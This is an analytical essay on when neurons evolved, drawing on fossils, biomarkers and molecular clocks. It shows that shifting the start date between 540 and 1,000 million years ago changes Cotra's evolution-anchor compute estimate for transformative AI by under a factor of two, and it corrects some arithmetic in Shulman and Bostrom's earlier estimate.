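Chemical evidence convinced most researchers that *Dickinsonia* was an animal. The White Sea rocks have never been very hot, and *Food sources for the Ediacara biota communities* reports that they preserve unusually good biomarkers, molecules that survive from once-living things. In 2018 Ilya Bobrovskiy, Jochen Brocks and colleagues extracted the organic film from *Dickinsonia* fossils about 558 million years old. Up to 93% of the steroid molecules in the best specimen came from cholesterol, the main steroid in animals,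 compared with only about 11% in the surrounding rock, where most came from algae.

Not everyone accepts that *Dickinsonia* was an animal. *Damaged Dickinsonia specimens provide clues to Ediacaran vendobiont biology* classes it as a vendobiont, a name for Ediacaran organisms that some researchers place outside the animal kingdom. The paper examines fossils with apparent wounds that had healed and looks for similar regrowth across living organisms.

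But cholesterol isn't evidence of neurons, since animals without neurons also make it. *Dickinsonia*'s way of feeding isn't evidence either, because placozoans feed in much the same way without neurons. *Dickinsonia* was hundreds of times wider than a placozoan, though. Coordinating such a large body by diffusing chemicals would have been slow, so it may have had a nerve net, although no fossil shows one.

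### Trails and burrows

One animal can leave thousands of tracks, and tracks survive in rocks where soft bodies do not. The oldest trails that many palaeontologists accept are from Mistaken Point in Newfoundland, where ash beds date the fossil surfaces to about 565 Ma. Alexander Liu, Duncan McIlroy and Martin Brasier described about 70 of them in 2010. The trails are up to 13 millimetres wide, and some have rows of crescent-shaped marks. A living sea anemone left similar marks with its muscular base when the team let it creep across sediment in a tank.

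If something like an anemone made these trails, it had muscles and a nerve net, but simpler things can leave similar marks. In 2008 biologists found grape-sized single cells called *Gromia* on the seabed off the Bahamas, at the ends of long furrows that looked much like worm trails. In laboratory experiments, gentle waves have also rolled clumps of microbes across sand, leaving winding trails. The crescents at Mistaken Point count against both explanations because they suggest a body that repeatedly pushed against the sediment. They don't rule out a slow creature that moved on cilia or by changing the shape of its cells.

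Burrows are stronger evidence, because it takes force to push through sediment. Some South Australian trails run beneath thin layers of sand and have raised edges where an animal pushed the grains aside. In 2020 Evans and colleagues matched these trails to *Ikaria*, a fossil about the size of a grain of rice with one end wider than the other. They inferred that it moved by contracting muscles in waves along its body, as an earthworm does. The South Australian beds have no datable ash, so researchers estimate their age at about 560 to 555 Ma from the similarity of their fossils to those of the White Sea. Li, Wei and colleagues also call the genus *Ikaria* controversial, but the trails would show muscular movement even if some other animal made them.

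Claims of much older trails are disputed. In 2012 Ernesto Pecoits and colleagues dated burrows in Uruguay to more than 585 million years ago, because granite of that age seemed to cut through the same rocks. Claudio Gaucher and colleagues replied that the burrows were in a much younger formation, around 300 million years old, that lies on top of the ancient rocks. In 1998 Adolf Seilacher and colleagues described worm-like tunnels in Indian sandstone that they thought was 1.1 billion years old. Later zircon dates put the sandstone at about 1.6 billion years, which made worms even less plausible, and most palaeontologists now think the marks are not animal burrows.

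### Claims of much older animals

Newfoundland's oldest large Ediacaran fossils are about 574 million years old, according to Lole Durbin and colleagues. The review *At the Origin of Animals* quoted an earlier estimate of 579 million years. The organisms were mostly fronds and leaf-like mats fixed to the deep sea floor. Most palaeontologists accept at least some of them as animals, but no one has identified mouths, muscles or limbs in them, and they have no close living relatives. They give a minimum age for animals, but probably not for neurons.

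Two older Chinese deposits contain fossils that may be animals with neurons. At Lantian, about 602 million years old, some carbon films have finger-like projections that a few researchers compare to the tentacles of cnidarians. Lole Durbin and colleagues think these films may be seaweeds, like most of the fossils there. The microscopic balls of cells at Weng'an, which are at most about 590 million years old, look like animal embryos but could equally be stages in the life of a single-celled relative of animals. A supposed tiny bilaterian from the same rocks turned out to get its key features from minerals that grew after it died. A confirmed cnidarian at Lantian would push the minimum age of neurons back by about 40 million years.

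The best evidence for animals before the Ediacaran is chemical. All complex cells make sterols, the family of molecules that includes cholesterol, and burial can turn these into tougher compounds called steranes. Living demosponges, the largest class of sponges, make an unusual sterol that becomes 24-isopropylcholestane. In 2009 Gordon Love and colleagues reported this sterane in rocks from Oman that are more than 635 million years old. Other scientists later found that some single-celled organisms make related sterols, and that heat can produce small amounts of the same steranes from the sterols of ordinary algae.

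Lole Durbin and colleagues think the evidence now favours sponges. Chemists have since identified two larger steranes from the same rocks, and the compounds occur in proportions close to those in living demosponges. The team describes an "emerging consensus" that sponges existed by 650 million years ago. The case for an even older candidate, a sterane called cryostane from Arizona rocks about 750 million years old, is weaker because nobody has found its parent sterol in a living animal.

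The oldest fossils claimed to be animal bodies are networks of tubes in 890-million-year-old reefs in northwest Canada, which Elizabeth Turner described in 2021 as "possible" sponges. The tubes are 20 to 30 thousandths of a millimetre wide and branch and rejoin much like the protein skeleton of a bath sponge. They occur in crevices and sheltered spots around the reef-building microbes, where a sponge might have lived on what the microbes produced.

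Critics reply that the tubes have no distinctive outer form and none of the mineral needles found in most sponges. Similar networks in younger limestone may have formed when microbial slime decayed and minerals filled the gaps. The lack of needles is a weak objection, since Lole Durbin and colleagues cite evidence that early sponges had only organic skeletons. The larger problem is that the first sponge bodies most palaeontologists accept date from the end of the Ediacaran, more than 300 million years after the tubes. Sponge biomarkers at 650 Ma would shorten that gap, but only to 240 million years.

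A genuine sponge from 890 Ma would show that neurons are more than 890 million years old only if the ancestors of sponges had neurons and sponges lost them. This would be true if comb jellies branched off first and neurons evolved only once. If sponges never had neurons, the fossil would show only that their lineage had separated from other animals by then. The other lineage could have gone without neurons for another 300 million years. The same reasoning applies to the biomarkers from 650 Ma.

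### The firmest minimum age

The best-supported minimum age for neurons is about 557 Ma, the younger end of *Auroralumina*'s range. That date depends on a single specimen, but without it the minimum would fall only to about 555 Ma, because *Kimberella* and the South Australian burrows are independent evidence of animals with nervous systems at that time. *Haootia* may also be as old as *Auroralumina*. If the Canadian *Kimberella* fossils are 567 million years old, or if an animal with muscles made the trails at Mistaken Point, the minimum rises to about 565 Ma.

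If cnidarians and bilaterians inherited their neurons from a common ancestor, this minimum applies to neurons in human ancestry as well as to neurons in any animal. A start date of 540 Ma is therefore at least 15 million years too recent. If comb jellies evolved neurons separately, the oldest good evidence for theirs is the Jiangchuan specimen, which is at least 539 million years old.

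## How old are the branch points according to molecular clocks?

Fossils put the minimum age of neurons in human ancestry at about 557 million years. Biologists use molecular clocks to estimate how much older they are. After two lineages split, each collects its own mutations, so the number of genetic differences between their living members is a rough measure of the time since the split.

Recent molecular clock estimates for the age of the common ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians range from about 570 to nearly 800 Ma. Most of the disagreement comes from the fossil limits that biologists use to calibrate the clocks, not from the genetic data.

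### The basic calculation

Suppose that two species differ by 0.12 substitutions per site. For every 100 positions compared, 12 changes have happened since the lineages split, including any that later changes overwrote. If each lineage changes at 1e-10 substitutions per site per year, the difference grows at twice that rate, because both lineages are changing. The time since the split is therefore

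0.12 / (2 × 1e-10) = 600 million years.

Biologists measure the 0.12 from the sequences, but they usually get the rate from another pair of species whose split they can date from fossils. If that pair split 300 million years ago and differs by 0.06 substitutions per site, the rate is 0.06 / (2 × 300 million), or 1e-10 substitutions per site per year. Without such a calibration, nobody can separate rate from time, because lineages that changed twice as fast would have reached a difference of 0.12 in 300 million years.

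### Where dates near a billion years come from

The first clock studies used a strict clock, which assumes that all lineages evolve at the same rate. In 1996 Gregory Wray, Jeffrey Levinton and Leo Shapiro applied one to seven genes and concluded that invertebrates had split from the ancestors of vertebrates about a billion years ago. *A late origin of the extant eukaryotic diversity* (2011) cites similar dates from earlier studies, between 970 and 1,040 Ma. These splits were among bilaterians, whose common ancestor already had neurons, so if the dates were right, the first neurons would be more than a billion years old.

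A strict clock gives wrong dates when the lineages used for calibration evolve at a different rate from the lineages being dated. In 2004 Kevin Peterson and colleagues found that vertebrates had evolved more slowly than insects, molluscs and sea urchins. Applying the vertebrate rate to all animals therefore dates their branch points too early. Peterson's team used invertebrate fossils for calibration and dated the common ancestor of bilaterians to between 573 and 656 Ma.

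Rates differ for many reasons. *On the origin of animals and placental mammals* (Álvarez-Carretero, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions DNA repair, genome size and population size, all of which affect how often mutations arise. *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution* (Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues, 2026) estimated a rate for each branch of the animal family tree. The fastest rate, on the branch leading to bilaterians, was about twice the average and about 60 times the slowest. A clock that applied the average rate to that branch would make it seem to have lasted about twice as long as it did.

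A single calibration can also make the estimates much less precise. In the 2011 study, a simple method dated the spread of the bilaterian lineages to between 473 and 691 Ma. Adding a calibration based on chickens widened the range to between 501 and 1,203 Ma, probably because some branches had changed so much more than others. The study's own average for the split between nematodes, insects and vertebrates was 619 Ma.

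In 2015, Fabia Battistuzzi, Sudhir Kumar and colleagues briefly revived very old dates, using a fast method called RelTime to put the origin of animals more than a billion years ago. RelTime should allow for varying rates of evolution, but *RelTime Rates Collapse to a Strict Clock* (2017) reports that it failed to do so for early animals. The reply also points out that the 2015 estimate's uncertainty range included dates younger than a billion years. A start date of a billion years ago therefore rests on methods that most specialists have abandoned.

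### How a relaxed clock works

A relaxed clock lets each branch of the tree evolve at its own rate. In the independent-rates version, each branch's rate is a separate draw from the same distribution. In the autocorrelated version, each branch's rate tends to be close to its parent branch's, so close relatives evolve at similar rates while distant ones can differ greatly.

Many combinations of rates and dates fit the sequences equally well, so the result depends partly on what the biologists assumed at the start. Most recent studies use Bayesian statistics to handle this. For each branch point they can calibrate, biologists specify a prior, which is a range of possible ages with a probability for each. The computer then gives more weight to ages that explain the sequences at plausible rates. This produces an interval with a 95% chance of containing the true date, if the assumptions are right.

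The minimum age in a prior comes from the oldest accepted fossil of the group. The maximum age is much harder to choose, because no fossil can show that a group did not yet exist. Biologists look for rocks that should have preserved the group but contain only its relatives, and use the age of those rocks as the maximum. They usually allow a 2.5% chance that the group is older.

Priors for different branch points also affect one another, because an ancestor must be older than its descendants. In *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (2024), Carlisle, Yin and colleagues allowed the common ancestor of bilaterians to have any age from 591 to 532 Ma. When they ran the program without any sequences, the fossil calibrations alone narrowed this range to 589–569 Ma, because the dates had to be consistent with those of other groups. Adding the sequences narrowed it further,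 to 578–568 Ma.

### Did animals originate before the Ediacaran?

Dos Reis, Thawornwattana and colleagues (2015) tested these choices most thoroughly in *Uncertainty in the Timing of Origin of Animals*, using 203 proteins and 34 fossil calibrations. With independent rates and a prior that treated all ages between the limits as equally likely, they dated the last common ancestor of living animals to 833–681 Ma. Autocorrelated rates gave 764–650 Ma. When they sorted the proteins into ten groups by how fast they evolved and analysed the groups separately, they got 834–787 Ma.

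The shape of the prior mattered even more for bilaterians. Priors with equal probabilities gave 638–615 Ma, while priors with a long tail of older ages gave 759–685 Ma. The second interval is entirely older than the team's 636 Ma maximum for bilaterians, because the requirement that ancestors be older than their descendants pushed the dates past it.

Combining most of their analyses, the team arrived at these intervals:

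- 833–650 Ma for the last common ancestor of living animals
- 746–626 Ma for the common ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians
- 688–596 Ma for the common ancestor of bilaterians

The real uncertainty is larger, because these intervals leave out the long-tailed priors and the alternative family trees. Also, 833 Ma is just the maximum age the team had set for animals. They described the whole first interval as Cryogenian, a period that geologists then started at 850 Ma. Geologists now start it at about 720 Ma, so part of the interval falls in the Tonian. *Dating early animal evolution using phylogenomic data* (2017), which also included comb jellies, placed the splits between all five animal lineages before 720 Ma.

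Carlisle and colleagues reached a very different result. They averaged their dates over 48 combinations of family tree, rate model and prior, and put the last common ancestor of living animals at 613–593 Ma, in the early Ediacaran. They dated bilaterians to 582–569 Ma and Eumetazoa, which includes comb jellies on the sponge-first version of their tree, to 591–578 Ma. The common ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians is no older than Eumetazoa and no younger than bilaterians, so it lived between about 591 and 569 Ma.

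The estimated age of the last common ancestor of all living animals depended little on whether comb jellies or sponges branched off first. It was 616–595 Ma with comb jellies first and 610–592 Ma with sponges first. The team also placed the last common ancestor of living comb jellies in the Cambrian, although they had only three species. If comb jellies evolved neurons separately, these dates mean they could have done so at any time from about 600 Ma to the Cambrian.

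### What changed between 2015 and 2024

Carlisle and colleagues started from the 2015 data set, added more species, and used similar clock models, so the genes were not responsible for the change. The main difference was in the fossil limits. For the last common ancestor of living animals, the 2015 study allowed any age from 833 to 553 Ma, while Carlisle and colleagues allowed only 609 to 574 Ma, a range one-eighth as wide.

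The team took the new maximum from the Lantian deposit in South China, which has well-preserved algae but no animals that the team accepts. Geologists had recently redated the deposit from about 635 to 602 ± 7 Ma. For bilaterians and Eumetazoa, the team used the fossils at Weng'an, also in South China, which geologists had redated from about 609 to 587 Ma. The minimum for animals rose because palaeontologists had reinterpreted the frond-like fossil *Charnia*, about 574 million years old, as a crown-group animal.

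Carlisle and colleagues acknowledge that older limits would have given older dates. They argue that their limits are justified because palaeontologists have searched both deposits intensively and found no animals, even though earlier clocks had predicted that many kinds existed by then.

Lole Durbin and colleagues challenged this argument in October 2026 using the Kheseen fossils, which include no certain animals although animals existed by then. Kheseen and Weng'an formed in similar settings, preserve equally fine detail and share about ten kinds of microfossil. If conditions at Kheseen could exclude or destroy animals, conditions at Weng'an could have done the same. The team made a similar case against Lantian by comparing it with algae-rich Miaohe.

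They then reran Carlisle and colleagues' analysis on its sponge-first tree with older maximum ages. The first row of the table gives the original result for the same tree and settings.

| Maximum age for animals (Ma) | Where the maximum comes from | All living animals | Eumetazoa | Bilaterians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 609 | Lantian, China | 599–590 | 587–580 | 578–568 |
| About 751 | Chuar Group, Arizona | 773–719 | 735–683 | 693–642 |
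| About 791 | Svanbergfjellet Formation, Svalbard | 811–732 | 766–693 | 715–649 |
| About 830 | Bitter Springs Group, Australia | 844–737 | 793–697 | 734–651 |
| 1,000 or 2,300 | Siberian microfossils, or the first large rise in oxygen | 904–724 | 839–689 | 760–650 |

In the first four rows, the average date for living animals stays within 50 million years of the maximum. The team's headline date of 800 to 700 Ma therefore depends partly on the limits it set, as Carlisle and colleagues' date did. Lole Durbin and colleagues admit that the older deposits fall short of their proposed standards, which include finding no trace of animals at many sites around the world. They suggest allowing a 30% chance that such a maximum is wrong, instead of the usual 2.5%.

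The last row is more informative, because raising the maximum from 1,000 to 2,300 Ma made almost no difference. The older limit is very safe, since the air before then had far too little oxygen for animals, but it barely constrains the result. The sequences and the calibrations on younger groups were enough to keep the estimated origin of living animals younger than about 900 Ma, which is good evidence against a start date of a billion years ago.

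Carlisle and colleagues' narrow intervals are harder to defend after this reply. They also conflict with the chemical evidence for sponges at 650 Ma, which Carlisle's team rejects and Lole Durbin's team accepts. But undermining a maximum age doesn't show that animals are older than that age, so an Ediacaran origin remains possible.

### Are the early animals missing?

Some gap between clock dates and the oldest fossils is unavoidable, because two lineages that have only just split look alike and nobody could assign their earliest fossils to one or the other. On Carlisle and colleagues' dates, this could explain most of the gap for animals as a whole, because the younger end of their interval is only 19 million years before *Charnia*. But if living animals go back 700 million years or more, over 100 million years of fossils are missing.

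One explanation is that early animals existed but left no recognised fossils. *Diversification dynamics of total-, stem-, and crown-groups* (2021) lists several possible reasons. The animals may have been rare, lived in only a few habitats or had bodies that seldom fossilised, or the rocks that contained them may have disappeared. Lole Durbin and colleagues add that oceans with little oxygen would have favoured small, thin bodies. The 2015 clock study cites erosion and tectonic activity around the start of the Cambrian, which destroyed many older rocks.

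*Moving and sensing without input and output* (2015) points out that, if the older dates are right, several lineages would have had neurons for tens of millions of years without leaving any fossil evidence. The alternative it describes is that the lineages split early but evolved neurons later and separately. That might explain the neurons of comb jellies, but it is a poor explanation for those of cnidarians and bilaterians, which have too much in common.

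Budd and Mann (2020), in *Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution*, argue that such a long hidden history is unlikely. If bilaterians had already split into many lineages while they were still tiny, each would have had to evolve a large body separately, at about the same time. Other Ediacaran animals were large, so conditions did not prevent large bodies from evolving. Budd and Mann also ask why the first trails and burrows of sizeable bilaterians appear only late in the Ediacaran.

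Budd and Mann's second argument comes from the order of the fossils. Animals appear first, then signs of more complex animals, then early relatives of bilaterians, then the bilaterian crown group, and finally its living subgroups. The steps are roughly 10 million years apart. Budd and Mann simulated this sequence 100,000 times for each of several average delays between a group's origin and its first fossil. When the average delay was much more than 10 million years, the groups rarely appeared in the observed order.

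This is a good argument against long delays that vary at random from group to group, but it is much weaker if something delayed all the groups together, such as a shortage of suitable rocks or a general limit on body size. Carlisle and colleagues stress that fossil finds are not random, because they depend on which environments the rocks preserve. Budd and Mann also wrote that no one had found an indisputable crown-group bilaterian from before the Cambrian. The Jiangchuan fossils have since made that claim harder to defend, though they are at most 15 million years older than the start of the Cambrian.

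### Are the clocks biased?

Budd and Mann attribute the gap to biologists' tendency to study unusually successful groups. Suppose new species arise at a steady average rate, and a typical group grows from one species to about 60 in 100 million years. By chance, some groups will branch more than usual early on and reach 200 species in the same time. Someone who assumed typical growth would calculate that a group of 200 species was about 130 million years old, which is 30 million years too old. Budd and Mann call this the large clade effect (a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants).

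To test whether this biases real clock software, they simulated 40 groups, each with 200 living species and a true age of 100 million years. They varied the underlying growth rate, so that 200 species was anywhere from a tenth of the expected number to ten times the expected number. They then ran simulated DNA from the living species through BEAST2, a dating program. It overestimated the ages of unusually large groups and underestimated those of unusually small ones. Scaled up to animals, this error would make a group twice the expected size that began at 545 Ma seem to have begun at about 625 Ma.

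The effect is real, but it may not explain much of the gap. Budd and Mann used 1,000 DNA positions in their main simulations, and the error shrank as they added more. For the groups that were ten times too large, they estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 informative positions would nearly remove the error, at least if the clock's rate was known and constant. The 2015 and 2024 studies used 38,577 and 30,031 protein positions, although not all of these are informative and real rates vary. Those studies and Lole Durbin's also used a different program, MCMCTree, which does not apply the assumption of steady branching to calibrated branch points in the same way. The 2021 study of diversification modelled rapid bursts of branching and got results compatible with ordinary clock dates.

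Molecular clocks could also give dates that are too old if genes changed unusually quickly in early animals and the clocks underestimated that speed. Guo and colleagues found the fastest rates on the deepest branches. They repeated the analysis on a timescale adapted from Budd and Mann's, with living animals beginning at 565 Ma and bilaterians at 545 Ma. Even then, peak rates were generally only about ten times the background rate, which is fast but not impossible. This doesn't show that the young dates are right, because Guo and colleagues had to assume a timescale before they could calculate any rates.

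In 2024 Budd and Mann made a simpler objection. They took the 2015 data, lowered the maximum age allowed for animals from 833 to 580 Ma, and got a date just under 580 Ma. They concluded that the sequences contain almost no information about the age of animals, since the estimated date moves with whatever maximum one chooses.

Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues replied by comparing the probability of the sequences under each set of limits, averaged over all the ages and rates allowed. With autocorrelated rates, the sequences were about 6e19 times as probable under the wider limits as under the 580 Ma maximum. The wider limits gave an age of 745–658 Ma. With the 580 Ma maximum, nearly all the probability for the age was close to 580 Ma, a sign that the sequences fitted an older date better.

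So the sequences do contain information about the date, but that enormous ratio is only as reliable as the models behind it. If early animals evolved faster than either rate model expects, the test would penalize young dates too heavily. The result also conflicts with the dates from Carlisle and colleagues, even though Philip Donoghue co-wrote both papers. The test did not include their limits, but its range of 745–658 Ma does not overlap with their 613–593 Ma. In some of their analyses that had comb jellies branching first, the upper end of the interval exceeded the 609 Ma maximum by up to 19 million years, which may be a milder sign of the same conflict.

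Missing fossils therefore seem to explain most of the gap better than biased clocks do. The sequences fit an origin of living animals before the Ediacaran somewhat better than one during it, but this evidence depends too much on the choice of models and age limits to rule out the younger dates.

### The outer limit and TimeTree's figure

Neurons almost certainly evolved after animals and choanoflagellates split. Choanoflagellates are single-celled and have no neurons, and a synapse needs two cells that do different jobs. If neurons had evolved before the split, choanoflagellates would have to descend from an animal-like ancestor with a nervous system, and there is no evidence of one. The date of the split is therefore a maximum age for neurons. Studies often put it at more than 800 Ma, but the ancestors of animals may have gone a very long time after it without neurons.

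TimeTree, the source of Cotra's figure of about 600 Ma, summarises dates from published studies. Its figures can change as its curators add new studies, and they also depend on the assumptions of the older ones. Two of its founders, Blair Hedges and Sudhir Kumar, co-wrote a strict-clock study in 1999 that put the origin of animals near a billion years ago. A TimeTree figure isn't separate evidence from the studies it draws on.

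Cotra meant 600 Ma to date the split between animals and other eukaryotes, but it is almost certainly too recent for that. The split must be older than the last common ancestor of living animals, which even Carlisle and colleagues place at 613–593 Ma. Her figure fits that ancestor much better.

The table gives dates in Ma for the branch points that could limit the age of neurons. The Budd and Mann column uses Guo and colleagues' version of their timescale, and the Lole Durbin column combines the results for maximum ages of 751, 791 and 830 Ma. If a study gives no separate date for the common ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians, the interval runs from the oldest date for the group that contains it to the youngest date for bilaterians.

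| Branch point | Budd and Mann | Carlisle and colleagues | dos Reis and colleagues | Lole Durbin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals split from choanoflagellates (outer limit) | Before 565 | Before 593 | Before 650 | Before 719 |
| First split among living animals | About 565 | 613–593 | 833–650 | 844–719 |
| Cnidarians split from bilaterians | 565–545 | 591–569 | 746–626 | 793–642 |
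| First split among living bilaterians | About 545 | 582–569 | 688–596 | 734–642 |

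## How far does the start date move the compute figure?

Fossils and molecular clocks leave the date of the first neurons uncertain by several hundred million years, but the evolution anchor isn't very sensitive to that date. If animals have always computed at the same total rate, moving the start date from 540 million to a billion years ago multiplies the total computation by 1.85. If early animals computed less than later ones, as they probably did, the change is smaller.

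### The total at a constant rate

The compute total is the number of years since the start date, multiplied by 3.156e7 seconds per year and by the neural compute rate. Cotra's rate is 1e25 FLOP/s. A start 600 million years ago is 1.9e16 seconds ago, which gives 1.9e41 FLOP.

| Start date (Ma) | Why someone might choose it | Total (FLOP) | Compared with 540 Ma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | Start of the Cambrian | 1.7e41 | 1.00 |
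| 557 | Best-supported fossil minimum | 1.8e41 | 1.03 |
| 600 | Cotra's figure from TimeTree | 1.9e41 | 1.11 |
| 800 | Old end of recent clock dates for the ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians | 2.5e41 | 1.48 |
| 1,000 | Strict-clock studies | 3.2e41 | 1.85 |

A factor of 1.85 is 0.27 orders of magnitude. The dates at the two ends of the range are the hardest to defend. Fossils show that 540 Ma is too recent, and a billion years depends on methods that most specialists have abandoned. Moving the start date from 557 to 800 Ma changes the total by a factor of 1.44, or 0.16 orders of magnitude.

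In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra said that her model's answer for the computation needed to train a transformative model spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Start dates from 540 to 1,000 Ma would account for about 0.27 of those orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.9. The number of nematodes alive at once is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, which would account for two, and the FLOP/s per animal could easily account for another two.

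Cotra allowed for uncertainty about the length of evolutionary history when she turned the anchor into a probability distribution. She then widened the distribution with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, mainly to cover the chance that researchers could manage with far less computation than evolution used. Independent uncertainties combine by adding their squares, so adding a small one to a large one barely increases the total. If the start date is equally likely to fall anywhere between 540 and 1,000 Ma on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is about 0.08 orders of magnitude. Combining that with a standard deviation of 5 gives 5.0006.

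### Rounding matters as much as the biology

Cotra rounded 1.9e16 seconds to 1e16, which lowered the total by 0.28 orders of magnitude, slightly more than it varies across the whole range of start dates. A count starting 1e16 seconds ago would begin at 317 Ma, when insects and four-legged animals already lived on land.

Her looser figure of a billion years would give 3.2e41 FLOP, so a reader could take 1e41, 1.9e41 or 3.2e41 from the same passage.

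The slip is more excusable because Cotra was working in whole powers of ten. On a logarithmic scale, anything between 3.2e15 and 3.2e16 seconds rounds to 1e16. That covers start dates from about 100 million to 1,002 million years ago, which just includes a billion years. At this level of precision, the date when neurons evolved doesn't affect the answer.

The same excuse applies to Ahuja and Schmidt's conversion of a billion years to 1e16 seconds, which is half an order of magnitude too low if taken literally. They posted their review in March 2024 as a draft, with a warning that it might not be fully fact-checked.

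The rounding matters when people compare Cotra's total with estimates close to it. Ahuja and Schmidt made two such estimates from the energy Earth has received from the Sun. They got 6e40 FLOP by converting that energy into computation at the efficiency of a human brain, and 2e40 at the efficiency of a whole human body. Cotra's rounded total is 1.7 times the brain-based figure, while the total for 600 million years is 3.2 times that figure. Their preferred revision, from 1e41 to about 2e40, is a much larger change than any start date in the table would make.

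*A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) reprints Cotra's passage in full without commenting on the dates. The essay is about her leaving out the computation needed to simulate an environment. Its low estimate of that computation is based on the computer game Minecraft, which Sempere thinks needs about 5e11 FLOP/s, or 5e27 FLOP over 1e16 seconds.

Misha Yagudin, who reviewed the essay, suggested a rough scale for judging such an omission. An extra 10% would be within the model's precision, an extra 100% would be "concerning", and an extra ten times the original estimate would be a mistake. Yagudin was talking about the environment, but the scale works for dates too. Moving the start from 540 to 600 Ma adds 11%, which is about the model's precision. Moving it to a billion years ago adds 85%, which is a little below the level Yagudin called concerning.

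### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

Eight years before Cotra's report, Shulman and Bostrom made a similar estimate in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They asked how fast a computer would have to be to rerun the evolution of nervous systems in one year. The required speed is proportional to the length of that evolutionary history. The computer must run a billion times faster than nature did to cover a billion years, or 540 million times faster to cover 540 million years.

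They started from insects. There are about 1e19 alive, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly (about 1e5), insects would have 1e24 neurons between them. They added another order of magnitude for other animals, including small crustaceans called copepods, birds, reptiles and mammals, and arrived at 1e25 neurons. They then considered several ways to simulate a neuron, from crude models that treat groups of neurons as single units to detailed models that divide each neuron into many compartments. The required speed is

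1e25 neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × 1e9.

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s. The table shows this range recalculated from their inputs, and the last column multiplies by the seconds in a year to give a total comparable with Cotra's.

| Type of neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Computer speed needed (FLOP/s) | Total over the year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as units | 1–10 | 1e34–1e35 | 3e41–3e42 |
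| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 1e37 | 3e44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley (realistic electrical activity) | 1.2e6 | 1e40 | 4e47 |
| Many compartments per neuron | 1.2e9–1.2e10 | 1e43–1e44 | 4e50–4e51 |

The high end agrees with Shulman and Bostrom's, but the low end should be 1e34, a thousand times higher than their 1e31. Their figure would require each neuron to use only a thousandth of an operation per second. They describe the crudest models as needing two to three orders of magnitude less computation than the simple ones, so they may have subtracted the three orders twice.

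The correction strengthens their argument. They wrote that even another century of hardware improvement would not close the gap between the fastest computer of the day, which ran at 1e16 FLOP/s, and the one they needed. Commodity computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. At that pace, reaching their stated low end of 1e31 FLOP/s would take 15 × 6.7, or almost exactly 100 years, which barely supports the claim. Reaching 1e34 would take about 120 years. The start date matters much less, because hardware improving at the same pace would cover a factor of 1.85 in 1.8 years.

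A second, smaller slip comes a page later, where Shulman and Bostrom say the same range pertains to the number of neural computations in our evolutionary past. But the range is a speed, and the number of computations is about 32 million times larger.

With the low end corrected, Shulman and Bostrom's lowest total is 3.2e41 FLOP, the same as Cotra's rate gives for a billion years. The match is partly luck, because the inputs differ. Shulman and Bostrom assume 1e25 neurons at one operation per second each. Cotra assumes 1e21 worms with about 300 neurons each, or 3e23 neurons in total, but at 10,000 FLOP/s per worm, each neuron performs about 33 operations per second. Combining Shulman and Bostrom's neuron count with Cotra's rate per neuron would raise the total by a factor of 33, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, which is more than five times the effect of the start date on a logarithmic scale.

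Shulman and Bostrom knew that a billion years was generous, and described it as longer than nervous systems "as we know them" have existed. With 600 million years, the low end would be 6e33 FLOP/s. That difference is negligible in a range that covers ten orders of magnitude even after the correction.

### What if the rate changed over time?

So far the rate has been constant, but there is no reason to think it was. Write R(t) for the neural compute rate at time t. The total is then

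total = ∫ R(t) dt,

taken from the start date to the present. In other words, divide the past into short periods, multiply the rate in each by its length, and add up the results. An early period with a low rate contributes little, however long it lasted.

The simplest version has two stages. Suppose animals have computed at 1e25 FLOP/s since 540 Ma and at some fraction r of that rate before then. For a start date of S million years ago, the total is the same as if animals had computed at the later rate for

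540 + r × (S − 540) million years.

If r is a tenth, a start at 600 Ma gives the same total computation as 546 million years at the later rate, and a start at 1,000 Ma gives the same as 586 million years. The extra 400 million years increase the total by only 7%.

| Rate before 540 Ma, compared with later | Total from 600 Ma (FLOP) | Total from 1,000 Ma (FLOP) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 1.71e41 | 1.72e41 | 0.7% |
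| One tenth | 1.72e41 | 1.85e41 | 7% |
| The same | 1.89e41 | 3.16e41 | 67% |
| Ten times | 3.60e41 | 1.62e42 | 350% |

The start date only becomes important in the last row, where early animals computed much more than later ones.

The rate may also have risen gradually. If it doubled every 100 million years to reach 1e25 FLOP/s today, the total would be about 4.5e40 FLOP, less than half of Cotra's estimate, and just over half of it would come from the past 100 million years. Moving the start from 540 to 1,000 Ma would add just over 2%. Nobody has measured how fast the rate rose, if it did, but an earlier start adds little when most of the computing is recent.

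A high rate of computation has to last for many millions of years to change the total, so humans' high rate doesn't mean they dominate it. A century of computing by seven billion people comes to only about a ten-millionth of the total counted from 600 Ma.

### Could early animals have computed more than later ones?

The start date could add an order of magnitude only if the early rate of computation were much higher than the later one. Multiplying the 540 Ma total by ten requires nine times that total to have been computed before 540 Ma. If neurons are a billion years old, animals had 460 million years to do this, so they would have had to compute at 10.6 times the later rate throughout. A later origin would require an even higher early rate, about 19 times the later one for a start at 800 Ma and 81 times for a start at 600 Ma.

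In Cotra's terms, a rate 10.6 times the later one means about 1.1e22 nematode-sized animals alive at any moment. That is slightly more than the highest estimate she cites for nematodes on land and in the sea combined today.

The early oceans probably could not have fed that many. Animals depend on photosynthesis for nearly all their food, and about half of today's photosynthesis happens on land, where there were no plants or animals before 540 Ma. Even if the early oceans had been as productive as modern ones, each unit of food would have had to support about 21 times as much neural computation as it does now. The early oceans were probably less productive, and they had less oxygen. Lole Durbin and colleagues think low oxygen would have favoured small, thin bodies, which is compatible with many animals but not with much food for each.

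The Cryogenian glaciations make it harder still, because ice covered much of the ocean for tens of millions of years and must have cut photosynthesis sharply. If animals did almost no computing during the Cryogenian's 85 million years, they would have needed 13 times the later rate for the rest of the time since a billion years ago.

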